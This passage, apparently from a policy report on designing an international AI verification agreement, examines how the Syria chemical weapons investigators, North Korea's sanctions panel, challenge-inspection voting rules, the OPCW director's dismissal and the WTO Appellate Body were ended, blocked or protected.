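| 24 October | One-year renewal, from the United States | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | One-year renewal with new wording on methods, from the United States | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Renewal with criticism of past methods, from Russia and China | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
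| 17 November | 30-day extension, from Japan | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

In the October dispute over timing, Nebenzia wanted the Council to receive the report, discuss it and only then decide on an extension, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. This order lets a government punish inspectors for a finding it dislikes, even though reading their work before renewing their mandate seems reasonable. Britain's ambassador called the proposal a cynical attempt to tie the mandate to the report. Egypt agreed that the two should be separate, and for that reason voted for the October draft and abstained on the November one. A treaty could avoid the problem by setting renewal dates well away from reporting dates, unless the inspectorate reports so often that every renewal follows a recent finding.

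In November Russia sought to reopen the case against Syria as well as to improve the investigators' methods. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate* records that Russia's draft would have sent teams to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat, the subjects of the report that had just blamed Syria, and would have welcomed Syria's "full and profound cooperation". The American draft called for high methodological standards and encouraged the investigators to tell the Council when they could not reach a site, but it did not reopen the case. Japan then offered a 30-day extension, during which the Secretary-General would collect every member's proposals for reform. Nebenzia replied that he could accept an extension only if it corrected the mechanism's "fundamental flaws", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate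 of Joint Mechanism* (2017). Japan's text would have kept the investigators at work while governments discussed those flaws, so it is hard to believe that Russia mainly wanted to fix them.

If the mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed nine votes to change it, and it had four. Because the mandate was about to expire, Russia could threaten to end the investigation unless the majority accepted its terms.

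The mechanism and the Council disagreed on when the mandate ended. The Council had renewed it on 17 November 2016 for "one year from the date of adoption". The mechanism's report gave its last day as 16 November 2017, but the Council voted on Japan's draft the next evening on the understanding that the mandate ran until midnight. This made no difference to the result, but an agreement with a fixed term should name the final day.

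### The OPCW takes over

The Fact-Finding Mission survived the vetoes because it belonged to the OPCW, but for seven months no international body could name the perpetrator of a new chemical attack in Syria. In April 2018, dozens of people died in an attack on Douma, near Damascus. A week later, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets without waiting for an international finding of responsibility.

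Britain then led an effort to move the work to a body without vetoes. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has one vote in the OPCW's Conference. On 27 June 2018, a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to instruct the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. 71 votes would have been enough, because the Convention requires a two-thirds majority of those voting on matters of substance.

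Russia objected that the Conference had no right to do this. The Convention does not mention assigning blame, so Russia argued that the parties would have to amend it first. Russia also argued that the Conference was taking over a function that belonged to the Security Council. Supporters relied on the Conference's broad power to act on any matter within the Convention's scope. They could also point to the Convention's verification annex, which requires investigators of alleged use to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons.

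No court has ruled on whether the OPCW may name those responsible for a chemical attack. Russia was right that naming a guilty government goes further than reporting where a chemical came from. But the Convention bans the use of chemical weapons and makes the OPCW responsible for ensuring that states comply. It would be odd if the organisation could establish that somebody had broken the ban but could not name the culprit when its evidence identified one. The Security Council also kept all its powers, because the new team could not try anyone or impose sanctions.

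After losing the vote, Russia tried to stop the team by blocking its funding. In November 2018 the Conference approved the funding by 99 votes to 27. Opponents needed more than a third of the votes to block it but had about a fifth.

The Investigation and Identification Team started work in 2019. It could investigate only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed as actual or likely chemical attacks and that the old mechanism had not reported on. Syria refused to deal with the team or let it into the country. In its first four reports, published between April 2020 and February 2024, the team nevertheless blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, one on Saraqib in February 2018 and the attack on Douma, and blamed ISIL for a mustard attack on Marea in 2015. In April 2021, after the Ltamenah report, the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in the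 OPCW. The Security Council had imposed no penalty over the old mechanism's findings, and Russia and China vetoed sanctions there in February 2017.

The vetoes also delayed the identification of the attacker at Ltamenah. The Fact-Finding Mission reported on 2 November 2017, while the Joint Investigative Mechanism still existed, that sarin had more than likely been used there, but the attacker was not identified until April 2020. The 2020 finding also strengthens the case against Syria over Khan Shaykhun, because it concerns sarin attacks by the same air force in the same area less than two weeks earlier.

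The new team can attribute attacks, as the old mechanism could, and its mandate has no expiry date, so a veto cannot end it by blocking renewal. However, it did not get the same access to Syria. In 2017 Syria had let the old mechanism's staff into the country three times, handed over records and allowed them to interview personnel at Shayrat. Russia's vote to create the mechanism may have encouraged this, since a body that Syria's main ally had helped to design was hard for Syria to dismiss. An earlier Security Council resolution still required Syria to cooperate with the OPCW, but nobody could make Bashar al-Assad's government comply before he fell in December 2024.

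### North Korea's sanctions and the experts who watched them

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee them. In 2009, after a second test, it added a Panel of Experts to investigate how North Korea evaded the sanctions. The Panel eventually had eight experts, including nationals of all five permanent Council members. It could not enter North Korea, so it worked from shipping records, satellite images, seized cargo and other governments' answers to its questions. It named ships, companies and countries in its reports.

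The Council renewed the Panel unanimously every year for 14 years, although it set no end date for the sanctions. In early 2024 the United States circulated a draft to renew it again. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the negotiations over five drafts. Russia wanted the sanctions to expire unless the Council renewed them each year. China wanted the committee to endorse the Panel's reports before they went to the Council. Since the committee decides by consensus, any one member could then have kept a report from reaching the Council.

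The United States could keep the sanctions in force indefinitely by vetoing any attempt to lift them. If they had expired every year, as Russia demanded, Russia could have ended them by itself after twelve months by vetoing their renewal. The other members would have had to give Russia this power over the sanctions to keep the Panel that monitored them for another year.

They offered smaller concessions instead. Under the final draft, the Council would review by April 2025 whether the sanctions were still appropriate, and the Panel's midterm report would be confidential. On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

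The timing of Russia's veto makes its purchases of North Korean weapons a more convincing explanation than its stated objections. Russia was buying the weapons for its war in Ukraine, which the sanctions forbid, and the Panel had said weeks before the veto that it was investigating these transfers, according to *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024). South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Russia did have a serious complaint that the sanctions had not stopped North Korea's weapons programme and were hurting its population, and China agreed that they should not be "set in stone". Russia also accused the Panel of printing biased information and analysing newspaper headlines, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.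 But Russia had voted for the same sanctions and the same Panel for years before it began buying the weapons.

The Panel's mandate expired on 30 April 2024. The sanctions still bind every UN member, and the committee still exists, but the UN no longer has a team of experts to investigate violations.

### A monitoring team outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven governments announced a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the reporting. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Russia cannot close the team because it has no vote over it.

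The team published its first report, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, in May 2025. It estimated that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, and at least 100 ballistic missiles. The second report, in October 2025, covered computer crime and estimated that North Korea had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. The Panel's general reports had ended, and the eleven governments chose to publish on one subject at a time.

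| | Panel of Experts | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Security Council resolution | Agreement among eleven governments |
| Membership | Eight experts, including a Russian and a Chinese national | Participating governments only |
| Access to North Korea | None | None |
| Main sources | Governments' replies, its own inquiries, public information | Members' intelligence, public information |
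| Reports | Twice a year in its later years, on the sanctions as a whole | Two in 2025, each on one subject |
| Who can end it | Any permanent member, by vetoing renewal | Its own members |

The team recovered much of the information, and it may be able to report more frankly on Russia than the Panel could. Its member states also have excellent intelligence services. Even before the veto, some of the Panel's members had questioned whether the Panel could report on individual missile launches at all.

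The new team's findings are easier to dismiss, however. Russia and China could not simply call a Panel investigation a Western product when their own experts had taken part in it. Every government behind the new team opposes North Korea's weapons programme, most of them arm Ukraine, and outsiders often cannot check the intelligence they rely on. A bank or port authority in a neutral country could treat a Panel report as the UN's own account of a sanctions breach, but it has to decide how far to trust a report from the eleven governments. The Panel could also question any UN member under a Council resolution calling on states to cooperate, whereas the new team can only ask as a group of interested governments.

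The OPCW's team kept more of its predecessor's legitimacy because an existing treaty organisation that almost every state belongs to could vote to take over the work. No such organisation covers the sanctions on North Korea, so the governments that wanted monitoring to continue had to do it themselves.

### When a fixed term is worth the risk

A fixed term makes it easier for a government to agree to an inspectorate. A government that is unsure can accept one for a year, see how it behaves and then let it lapse, without having to persuade anyone else to close it. If the alternative is no inspectorate, this easy exit may be worth accepting. Suppose an open-ended body would last ten years but governments have only a one-in-five chance of agreeing to it. Its expected life is two years, so a fixed-term body that they are certain to accept does better if it lasts longer than that. The Joint Investigative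 Mechanism lasted a little over two years and the Panel almost fifteen.

It is plausible that the one-year term won Russia's vote in 2015, but nobody can prove it, because the Council routinely gives such bodies short mandates. Russia had good reason to fear what investigators would find in Syria, and a body that the United States could keep open by veto would have been a much larger risk. Without the mechanism, there might have been no findings on six attacks and no precedent for the OPCW's team to build on.

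The other argument for fixed terms is that they force governments to review an inspectorate's work. UNMOVIC's open-ended mandate let the Council leave it idle for years. A treaty can require a review without setting an expiry date, but a majority can ignore the complaints that a review produces. An expiry date gives the minority some leverage, which is why Russia and China obtained concessions in the 2024 draft that they probably could not have won in an ordinary debate. In the Security Council, only the permanent members had this leverage. Bolivia shared many of Russia's objections to the Syrian investigation, but its vote alone could not have blocked renewal.

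These benefits have to outweigh the disruption of each renewal and the risk of closure. Staff look for other jobs before the mandate ends, and an eighteen-month investigation does not fit easily into a one-year term. Investigators also have to report on governments that will soon decide whether to keep them. The Joint Investigative Mechanism does not appear to have softened its findings for this reason. It blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun two days after the first veto, when a milder report might still have saved it. But drafters should not count on every inspectorate to do the same.

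A fixed term is reasonably safe as long as no member with a veto has enough to lose from the body's reports to end it. That was true of the Panel for most of its existence, but Russia vetoed its renewal soon after Russia's own arms purchases came under investigation. If an AI agreement let the United States and China veto renewal, either might do the same on the first expiry date after the inspectors found something serious.

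## Votes to block or allow a single inspection: the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties

Two treaties of the 1990s let a council block a single inspection. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes ahead unless its council votes to stop it, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lets inspectors look for evidence of a suspected nuclear explosion only if its council votes to send them. Neither treaty lets one government block an inspection alone, whereas the consensus rule in MIRI's November draft would let the United States or China do so. No government is known to have used either procedure, so any comparison has to rest on the treaty texts and negotiating records.

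### A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A party to the Convention may request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, including at undeclared sites. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* reproduces the procedure. The requesting party sends its request to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection.

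The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which otherwise goes ahead. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and the Council must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Mere doubt about the accusation is not a proper ground for a government to vote against the inspection, although nobody checks its motives. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

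The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the timetable for the visit. The accused state must be told the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, but the accuser can keep it secret until then. A council member friendly to the accused may therefore learn which country is under suspicion before it learns the location to be inspected.

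Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the host must begin recording vehicles leaving the site, and within 36 hours it must bring the inspectors to the site's edge. The two sides may negotiate for another 72 hours over the perimeter. If they cannot agree, the host's proposed perimeter applies, but it must enclose the whole area the accuser named. The host must let the inspectors enter within 108 hours of the landing. They may then stay for 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

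A host given the minimum warning has five days before anyone enters if it uses all the time it is allowed. For about the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves the site. After that, the host would struggle to truck out a production line unnoticed, but the inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. A factory that its government has already declared gets less time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a US Commerce Department guide for companies, puts the limit at 27 hours after the inspectors land if the host accepts the requested perimeter.

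Most of the political judgement comes after the inspection, when the Council reviews the inspectors' final report and considers whether the host broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser abused that right, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

### An on-site inspection under the test ban treaty

The test ban treaty has a council of 51 members (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). A request for an inspection must rest on technical evidence from the treaty's worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, from the requesting country's satellites and similar equipment, or from both.

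The Director-General passes the request to the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which the state must give within 72 hours. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. Staff prepare for the inspection while the governments on the council deliberate, so the vote need not delay an approved inspection. If fewer than 30 members vote in favour, preparations stop and the request goes no further. The inspection team must reach the country within six days of the request.

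Once the inspection has begun, it continues by default. The team sends the council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the council then has 72 hours to end the inspection by a majority of all members, or 26 votes. But the inspectors need 26 votes in favour to drill for radioactive samples or to stay beyond 60 days, and the council can add at most 70 days. If the inspectors recommend stopping after the council has let the inspection continue, it ends unless two-thirds of all members vote to keep it going.

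| Decision | Votes needed | Outcome without those votes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a chemical weapons challenge inspection | 31 of 41 | The inspection goes ahead |
| Start a test ban inspection | 30 of 51 | No inspection |
| End a test ban inspection after the progress report | 26 of 51 | The inspection continues |
| Allow drilling | 26 of 51 | No drilling |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 of 51 | The inspection ends on day 60 |
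| Continue against the inspectors' advice | 34 of 51 | The inspection ends |

### The same accusation under both rules

Suppose one state accuses another of a violation and neither has a seat on the council. To compare the voting rules alone, we can apply both to a council of 51 members, three-quarters of which is 39. Twenty members want an inspection, 16 oppose it, and 15 abstain to avoid offending either side.

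Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead because opponents have only 16 of the 39 votes needed to block it. It fails under the test ban rule, which requires 30 votes in favor, because supporters have only 20. The table shows some other ways the council might divide.

| For the inspection | Against | Abstaining | Chemical weapons rule | Test ban rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 15 | Goes ahead | Blocked |
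| 29 | 0 | 22 | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| 13 | 38 | 0 | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| 30 | 21 | 0 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 12 | 39 | 0 | Blocked | Blocked |

In the second row, no member votes against the inspection, but the test ban rule still blocks it. Under that rule, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against the inspection, whereas under the chemical weapons rule it has the same effect as a vote in favour. A suspected state with many trading partners would find it much easier to persuade 22 of them to abstain than to persuade 39 to declare publicly that the accusation is frivolous.

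Suppose 30 governments vote to start a test ban inspection, but ten of them lose interest when the first report is inconclusive. With 20 in favour, 16 against and 15 abstaining, the inspection continues, because stopping it takes 26 votes. But 20 votes are too few to let the inspectors drill or stay beyond 60 days. Drilling may be the only way to get radioactive samples from a deep explosion, so the council could let the inspection continue and still prevent it from settling the question.

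Both treaties bar the accuser and the accused from voting but still count the majority over all members of the council, so a vote against has the same effect as an abstention. If both governments sit on the chemical weapons council, 39 members can vote and it still takes 31 votes to stop the inspection. Only the accused loses a vote that could have affected the result. On the test ban council, 49 members could vote and it would still take 30 votes to start an inspection, so there only the accuser would lose such a vote. Barring both governments therefore helps the side that the default already favours, which is the accuser under the chemical weapons treaty and the accused under the test ban treaty.

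A test ban council member would probably, but not certainly, lose its vote. Under the treaty, the two states "may participate in the deliberations" without voting, which on a plain reading includes council members. But the US government's analysis, in FAS's *Article IV*, explains the clause only as a way to let states without a seat present their case.

### Why the negotiators chose different rules

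The chemical weapons rule goes back to a draft treaty that US Vice President George Bush presented in 1984. It called for inspections "anytime, anywhere", according to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Some observers thought the Americans were counting on a Soviet refusal, but in 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev indicated that he could agree. American defence and intelligence officials then had to take seriously the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own sites, and in 1991 the United States proposed a much weaker procedure.

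Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands resisted. After the Gulf War, governments also learned how much Iraq had hidden from the IAEA's inspectors, and most came to favour strong inspection powers. Australia then offered a compromise, which the United States accepted. It kept short-notice inspections but added ways to protect secrets and deter frivolous requests.

Many of the same diplomats later negotiated the test ban. They called a rule like the chemical weapons one "red light" and a rule that requires approval "green light". The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that the United States and most Western governments wanted a red light so that inspectors could arrive before the evidence faded. Aftershocks die away, and UNIDIR reports China's view that xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can reveal a nuclear test, would disappear after two weeks. China,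 India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel wanted a green light that required a large majority, because they feared that rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on military sites.

In May 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed that an inspection go ahead only if a simple majority, or 26 members, voted for it. The United States complained but was prepared to accept this. China rejected it, arguing that sending inspectors was a matter of substance, for which the treaty elsewhere required a two-thirds majority. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three-fifths, which would have meant 31 votes. In August, after China had made clear that it could not sign without a concession, the United States agreed to 30 votes.

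China had been wary of intrusive inspections in the chemical weapons talks too, but it probably had more bargaining power over the test ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it, whereas the test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including China, have ratified it.

The two governments had also disagreed about using evidence from spy satellites. China objected that only a few rich states had good ones and could use what they saw selectively. The United States insisted on the right to use such evidence, partly because its military and intelligence agencies might otherwise have told the Senate that the treaty was unverifiable. The Acronym Institute recounts that China conceded this point and then concentrated on getting a stricter voting rule. That bargain makes some sense, because if an accusation may rest on pictures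 that most governments cannot check, they can reasonably want a say before inspectors are sent.

The scale of the inspections may also have mattered. Chemical weapons inspectors get 84 hours at one site, while a test ban team could spend up to 130 days searching as much as 1,000 square kilometres. But that scale better justifies a vote on the later stages than a difficult vote at the start. Iran and Australia had each proposed something like this. In Iran's draft, a short first visit would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objected, and only a longer, more intrusive second phase would need two-thirds in favour. Australia's draft was similar when the evidence came from the treaty's own sensors. The final treaty does nearly the reverse, putting the hardest vote at the start, when the evidence is fading fastest, and an easier one later. The Iranian and Australian approach seems better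 suited to the problem, and the final rule is easier to explain by what China was willing to sign.

### How managed access protects secrets

Under both treaties, a government must let inspectors into a suspected site, but it can protect its secrets there by negotiating what the inspectors see inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention's term for this is managed access.

The Convention lists some of the permitted methods. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to whether particular banned chemicals are present, so that inspectors do not learn what else the factory makes. It may ask them to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering every one. In exceptional cases, it may admit only a single inspector to part of the site.

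In return, the host must allow as much access as it can and make every reasonable effort to dispel the suspicion in other ways. If it has covered a large object, for example, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may not use these rights to hide a violation. No official at the site can overrule a host that covers too much, but the inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The Council must then decide whether the host was hiding a weapon or only protecting a secret.

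Managed access gives the inspected state a small override that it can use without winning a vote. This weakens the inspection but makes it harder to oppose in principle, because a government can no longer claim that admitting inspectors means revealing every secret in the building.

The host country's law can also obstruct an inspection. If an American company refused to let inspectors in, the Bureau of Industry and Security would help the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant, whose terms might affect how the inspection was carried out. The Convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, but these limits do not excuse a government that is concealing a violation.

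An AI agreement could not copy the list of methods unchanged. Inspectors can still see a chemical factory's tanks and pipes after staff log off the computers, but logging off the computers in a data centre would hide the activity they came to check. They would need a way to confirm how the chips were being used without seeing the model. The exit rules would also need to change, because a person could carry out a trained model on a storage device in their pocket.

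### Why nobody has used these procedures

The test ban treaty is not in force, so it has no council to vote on inspections. In 2018 the Arms Control Association listed eight states whose ratification was still missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The two governments that settled on the 30-vote rule have therefore never brought it into operation. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, even though American negotiators had won the right to use satellite evidence largely to satisfy the Senate.

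The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and a country that accuses another of breaking it has little reason to fear losing the vote on an inspection. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security recorded in 2006 that no challenge inspection had taken place anywhere, and none is known to have taken place since. The United States has publicly accused other parties of breaking the Convention but has not requested a challenge inspection.

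The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but deterrence cannot be the whole explanation, because Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining the Convention.

The political consequences of a request probably explain more. A request is a formal accusation made in front of the whole Council. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence, even if it moved the evidence in the days before they got in. The accuser also has to give the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or the capabilities of a satellite. The accused can respond with a request of its own, so a government with sensitive military laboratories may prefer to leave a suspicion unresolved rather than start an exchange of inspections. It can also take less confrontational steps, such as asking for a clarification, which the other state must provide within ten days.

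Governments may also worry about appearing to abuse the procedure, since the Council can investigate the accuser's conduct and make it pay for the inspection. This seems a weaker deterrent for an accuser with good evidence. During the test ban talks, China and others feared malicious requests for inspections, but the chemical weapons procedure, which is much easier to start, has not produced any. This suggests the fear was exaggerated, although the risk of retaliation may have deterred both malicious and honest accusers.

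Challenge inspections can also become harder to request the longer they go unused. After almost thirty years without one, the first would look like a much graver accusation than it would have in 1998. The IAEA has had a similar experience with special inspections since North Korea refused one in 1993. Governments may rarely ask for a visit to an undeclared site if the only way to get one is to accuse the site's owner, even when the voting rule favours inspection.

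The chemical attack on Douma in April 2018 was an obvious occasion to request a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have done so instead of bombing Syria, and it questions their choice of one target. Russia could not have vetoed the request. To block it, Russia would have needed 31 votes on the Council within 12 hours. That June, Russia and its supporters cast only 24 votes in the whole OPCW Conference.

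But winning the vote would not have guaranteed a useful inspection. The OPCW team that investigated the Douma attack had Syria's formal consent, yet it reached Damascus on 14 April and did not get to the site until 21 April, after a UN security team had come under fire there. The allies had also decided that Syria was guilty and wanted to punish it. An inspection that found a suspected weapons site empty would have made the bombing harder to justify, which may be partly why they did not request one.

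## Removing the head or leaving posts empty: the OPCW in 2002 and the WTO Appellate Body

In April 2002, governments removed José Bustani as Director-General of the OPCW with three years of his term left, although the Chemical Weapons Convention has no procedure for dismissing a Director-General. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) also have no procedure for suspending its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, but the United States stopped it from functioning in December 2019 by blocking appointments to its empty seats. In both cases, governments used ordinary powers over appointments and money.

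### The campaign against Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. Three years later, governments renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005, with strong US support, according to the Sun Journal. In letters to foreign ministers, included in OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), Bustani wrote that US officials had asked Brazil in January 2002 to recall him, and that Brazil had replied that it had no say in his future. On 28 February, he wrote, US officials asked him directly to resign, and he refused.

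The American complaints concerned Bustani's management. Ambassador Donald Mahley, whose speech appears in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*, accused him of overspending in 2000, treating staff arbitrarily and failing to give governments reliable financial information. The organisation was so short of money that it had cut back inspections. Mahley also quoted a private offer from Bustani, who was prepared to replace his Australian deputy with an American chosen by Washington while looking for ways to avoid a special session on his own future. If Mahley quoted the offer accurately, it reflects poorly on Bustani, who on the same day had circulated a paper promising that large contributors would get no special treatment.

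Bustani answered that auditors had found no mismanagement and that the OPCW's chief financial officers had all been Americans nominated by the US government. He blamed the cuts on inadequate budgets and late payers, including the United States, which owed €1.6 million. He offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but he said the United States declined.

Outside observers disagreed about the Director-General. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) quotes Trevor Findlay, head of a London verification institute, who thought the organisation's management left much to be desired but also blamed the United States for not paying its dues. Douglas Scott, who led a Canadian disarmament group, examined a US list of about thirty complaints, found no legal grounds for dismissal and attributed about a quarter of them to the inadequate budget. Both men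 may have been right, since a head can manage an organisation badly without committing misconduct.

Bustani came to believe that the real reason for his removal was that he had been encouraging Iraq to join the Convention. Joining would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors while the United States was building a case for war. In 2013 he said that the efforts to remove him began in late 2001, when Iraq showed interest in joining (Common Dreams, 2013). He also recalled that John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, had given him 24 hours to resign, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. In 2002 a State Department official had called the Iraq explanation "silly".

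Iraq was probably one of several American motives. The timing fits Bustani's account, and he wrote at the time that the Americans had listed his approach to Iraq among his "ill-conceived initiatives". But Iraq's membership would not have removed the main American grievance, because Iraq was keeping out UN inspectors who already had a right to enter. Bustani had also quarrelled with Washington over budgets and insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country.

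### The same support failed in one vote and succeeded in another

In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call on Bustani to resign, but the motion failed. The United States then gathered enough support to convene a special session of the Conference, where every party has a vote. The Conference dismissed him on 22 April, with immediate effect. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002) lists how each government voted.

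| | Executive Council, March | Conference, April |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Majority required | Two-thirds of all 41 members | Two-thirds of those voting for or against |
| Votes needed | 28 | 37 |
| Result | Failed | Passed |
| Result under the other body's rule | Would have passed | Would have failed |

In the Conference, the motion to remove Bustani won 87 per cent of the votes cast, but a third of the OPCW's 145 members voted for it. Bustani had warned foreign ministers that abstentions, which had helped him in the Council, would hurt him in the Conference. The motion would have failed if 18 of the 43 governments that abstained had voted against it.

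Governments also had to think about the organisation's money. Bustani wrote that the United States had threatened to withhold its contribution, 22 per cent of the OPCW budget, unless he left. In OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he put that year's American contribution at €12 million, half of it already paid, and asked whether the other €6 million was too high a price for independence. The Arms Control Association reported speculation among observers after the vote that some governments had gone along with the United States to protect the organisation's funding. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had agreed to pay other countries' overdue contributions in return for their support, but the State Department denied this.

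The legal basis for the dismissal was weak. The OPCW's own Legal Adviser had told the Executive Council that the Convention did not provide for ending a Director-General's term early, according to OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), the American text, relied on a clause that lets the Conference take decisions on any matter within the Convention's scope, and its only ground was a "lack of confidence" in Bustani. The Conference used its broad powers again in 2018, when it instructed the OPCW's staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A majority can use a clause this broad to strengthen an inspectorate or to remove its head.

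### Why the dismissal was unlawful

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations, including the OPCW. The OPCW argued that the Tribunal had no jurisdiction, because a Director-General was not a staff member and the Conference's decision was political. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected both arguments. It held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the reasons are political, and that the Tribunal could review the decision even though the organisation's highest body had made it.

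The judges accepted that the United States had convened the special session correctly and that the Conference had broad powers. But they called the stated reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague" and found that Bustani had had no procedural guarantee. They reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that this independence protects the organisation as well as the individual. If the governments that appoint a head could end the term whenever they liked, officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. The judges left open dismissal for grave misconduct, but only if the accused could mount an effective defence before an independent and impartial body. They did not decide whether American financial pressure also made the dismissal unlawful, because they had already found it unlawful on these other grounds.

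The tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal and ordered the OPCW to pay his salary and benefits up to 12 May 2005, minus what he had received on leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 for costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he intended to give to the OPCW's programme of assistance to developing countries.

Bustani did not return to office because he had not asked to be reinstated. Reinstating him would also have meant displacing a second Director-General, since the Conference had appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina to a four-year term almost a year before the judgment.

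The compensation was also too small to deter a determined government. In OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), the Conference set Pfirter's net base salary at up to $142,813 a year, so three years' pay at that rate would come to about $430,000 before allowances. The OPCW had to pay Bustani from its own budget. The United States, which led the campaign, contributed 22 per cent of that budget and so would have borne roughly $100,000 of the cost.

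Reviewing a dismissal before it takes effect would protect a Director-General much better. An agreement could list the permitted causes, such as corruption, serious breach of duty or incapacity, and require an independent panel to confirm one of them before the council votes. The list should probably include persistent mismanagement, because otherwise governments would have to keep an honest but incompetent head for years. The panel would need a short deadline, and a deputy could take over sensitive work during the review. MIRI's drafts have none of these protections and let the council recall the Director-General without giving a reason.

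The agreement should also name the tribunal that hears any later appeal. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, began putting such a clause in its Director-General's contract in 1999. The OPCW did not include one in Pfirter's terms in July 2002, although the dispute over Bustani was recent. Those terms allowed him to resign on six months' notice but had no rule on removal.

Protection against dismissal does not make a head fully secure, because governments have more often used other means. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004) gives two examples. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali did not get a second term, and the United States left UNESCO partly because it disliked how the agency's Director-General ran it. A single, longer term would remove the threat of non-renewal, but no rule about appointments can stop a government from leaving the organization.

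### How the United States emptied the Appellate Body

The Appellate Body judges disputes and does not carry out inspections. When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case first, and either side can appeal on points of law. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once.

The governments that designed the WTO Appellate Body in the 1990s made its rulings hard to block. A ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. But the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit, fills each vacancy on the Appellate Body by consensus. A single objection therefore leaves a seat empty, even if it comes from a government that has lost a case.

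The United States had already used this power in 2016, under President Obama, when it refused a second term to the South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. From the summer of 2017, the Trump administration blocked every attempt to fill a vacancy. As terms ran out, membership fell to three by October 2018, the minimum needed to hear an appeal. Two of the three members' terms ended on 10 December 2019, so the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals. Its last member left in November 2020.

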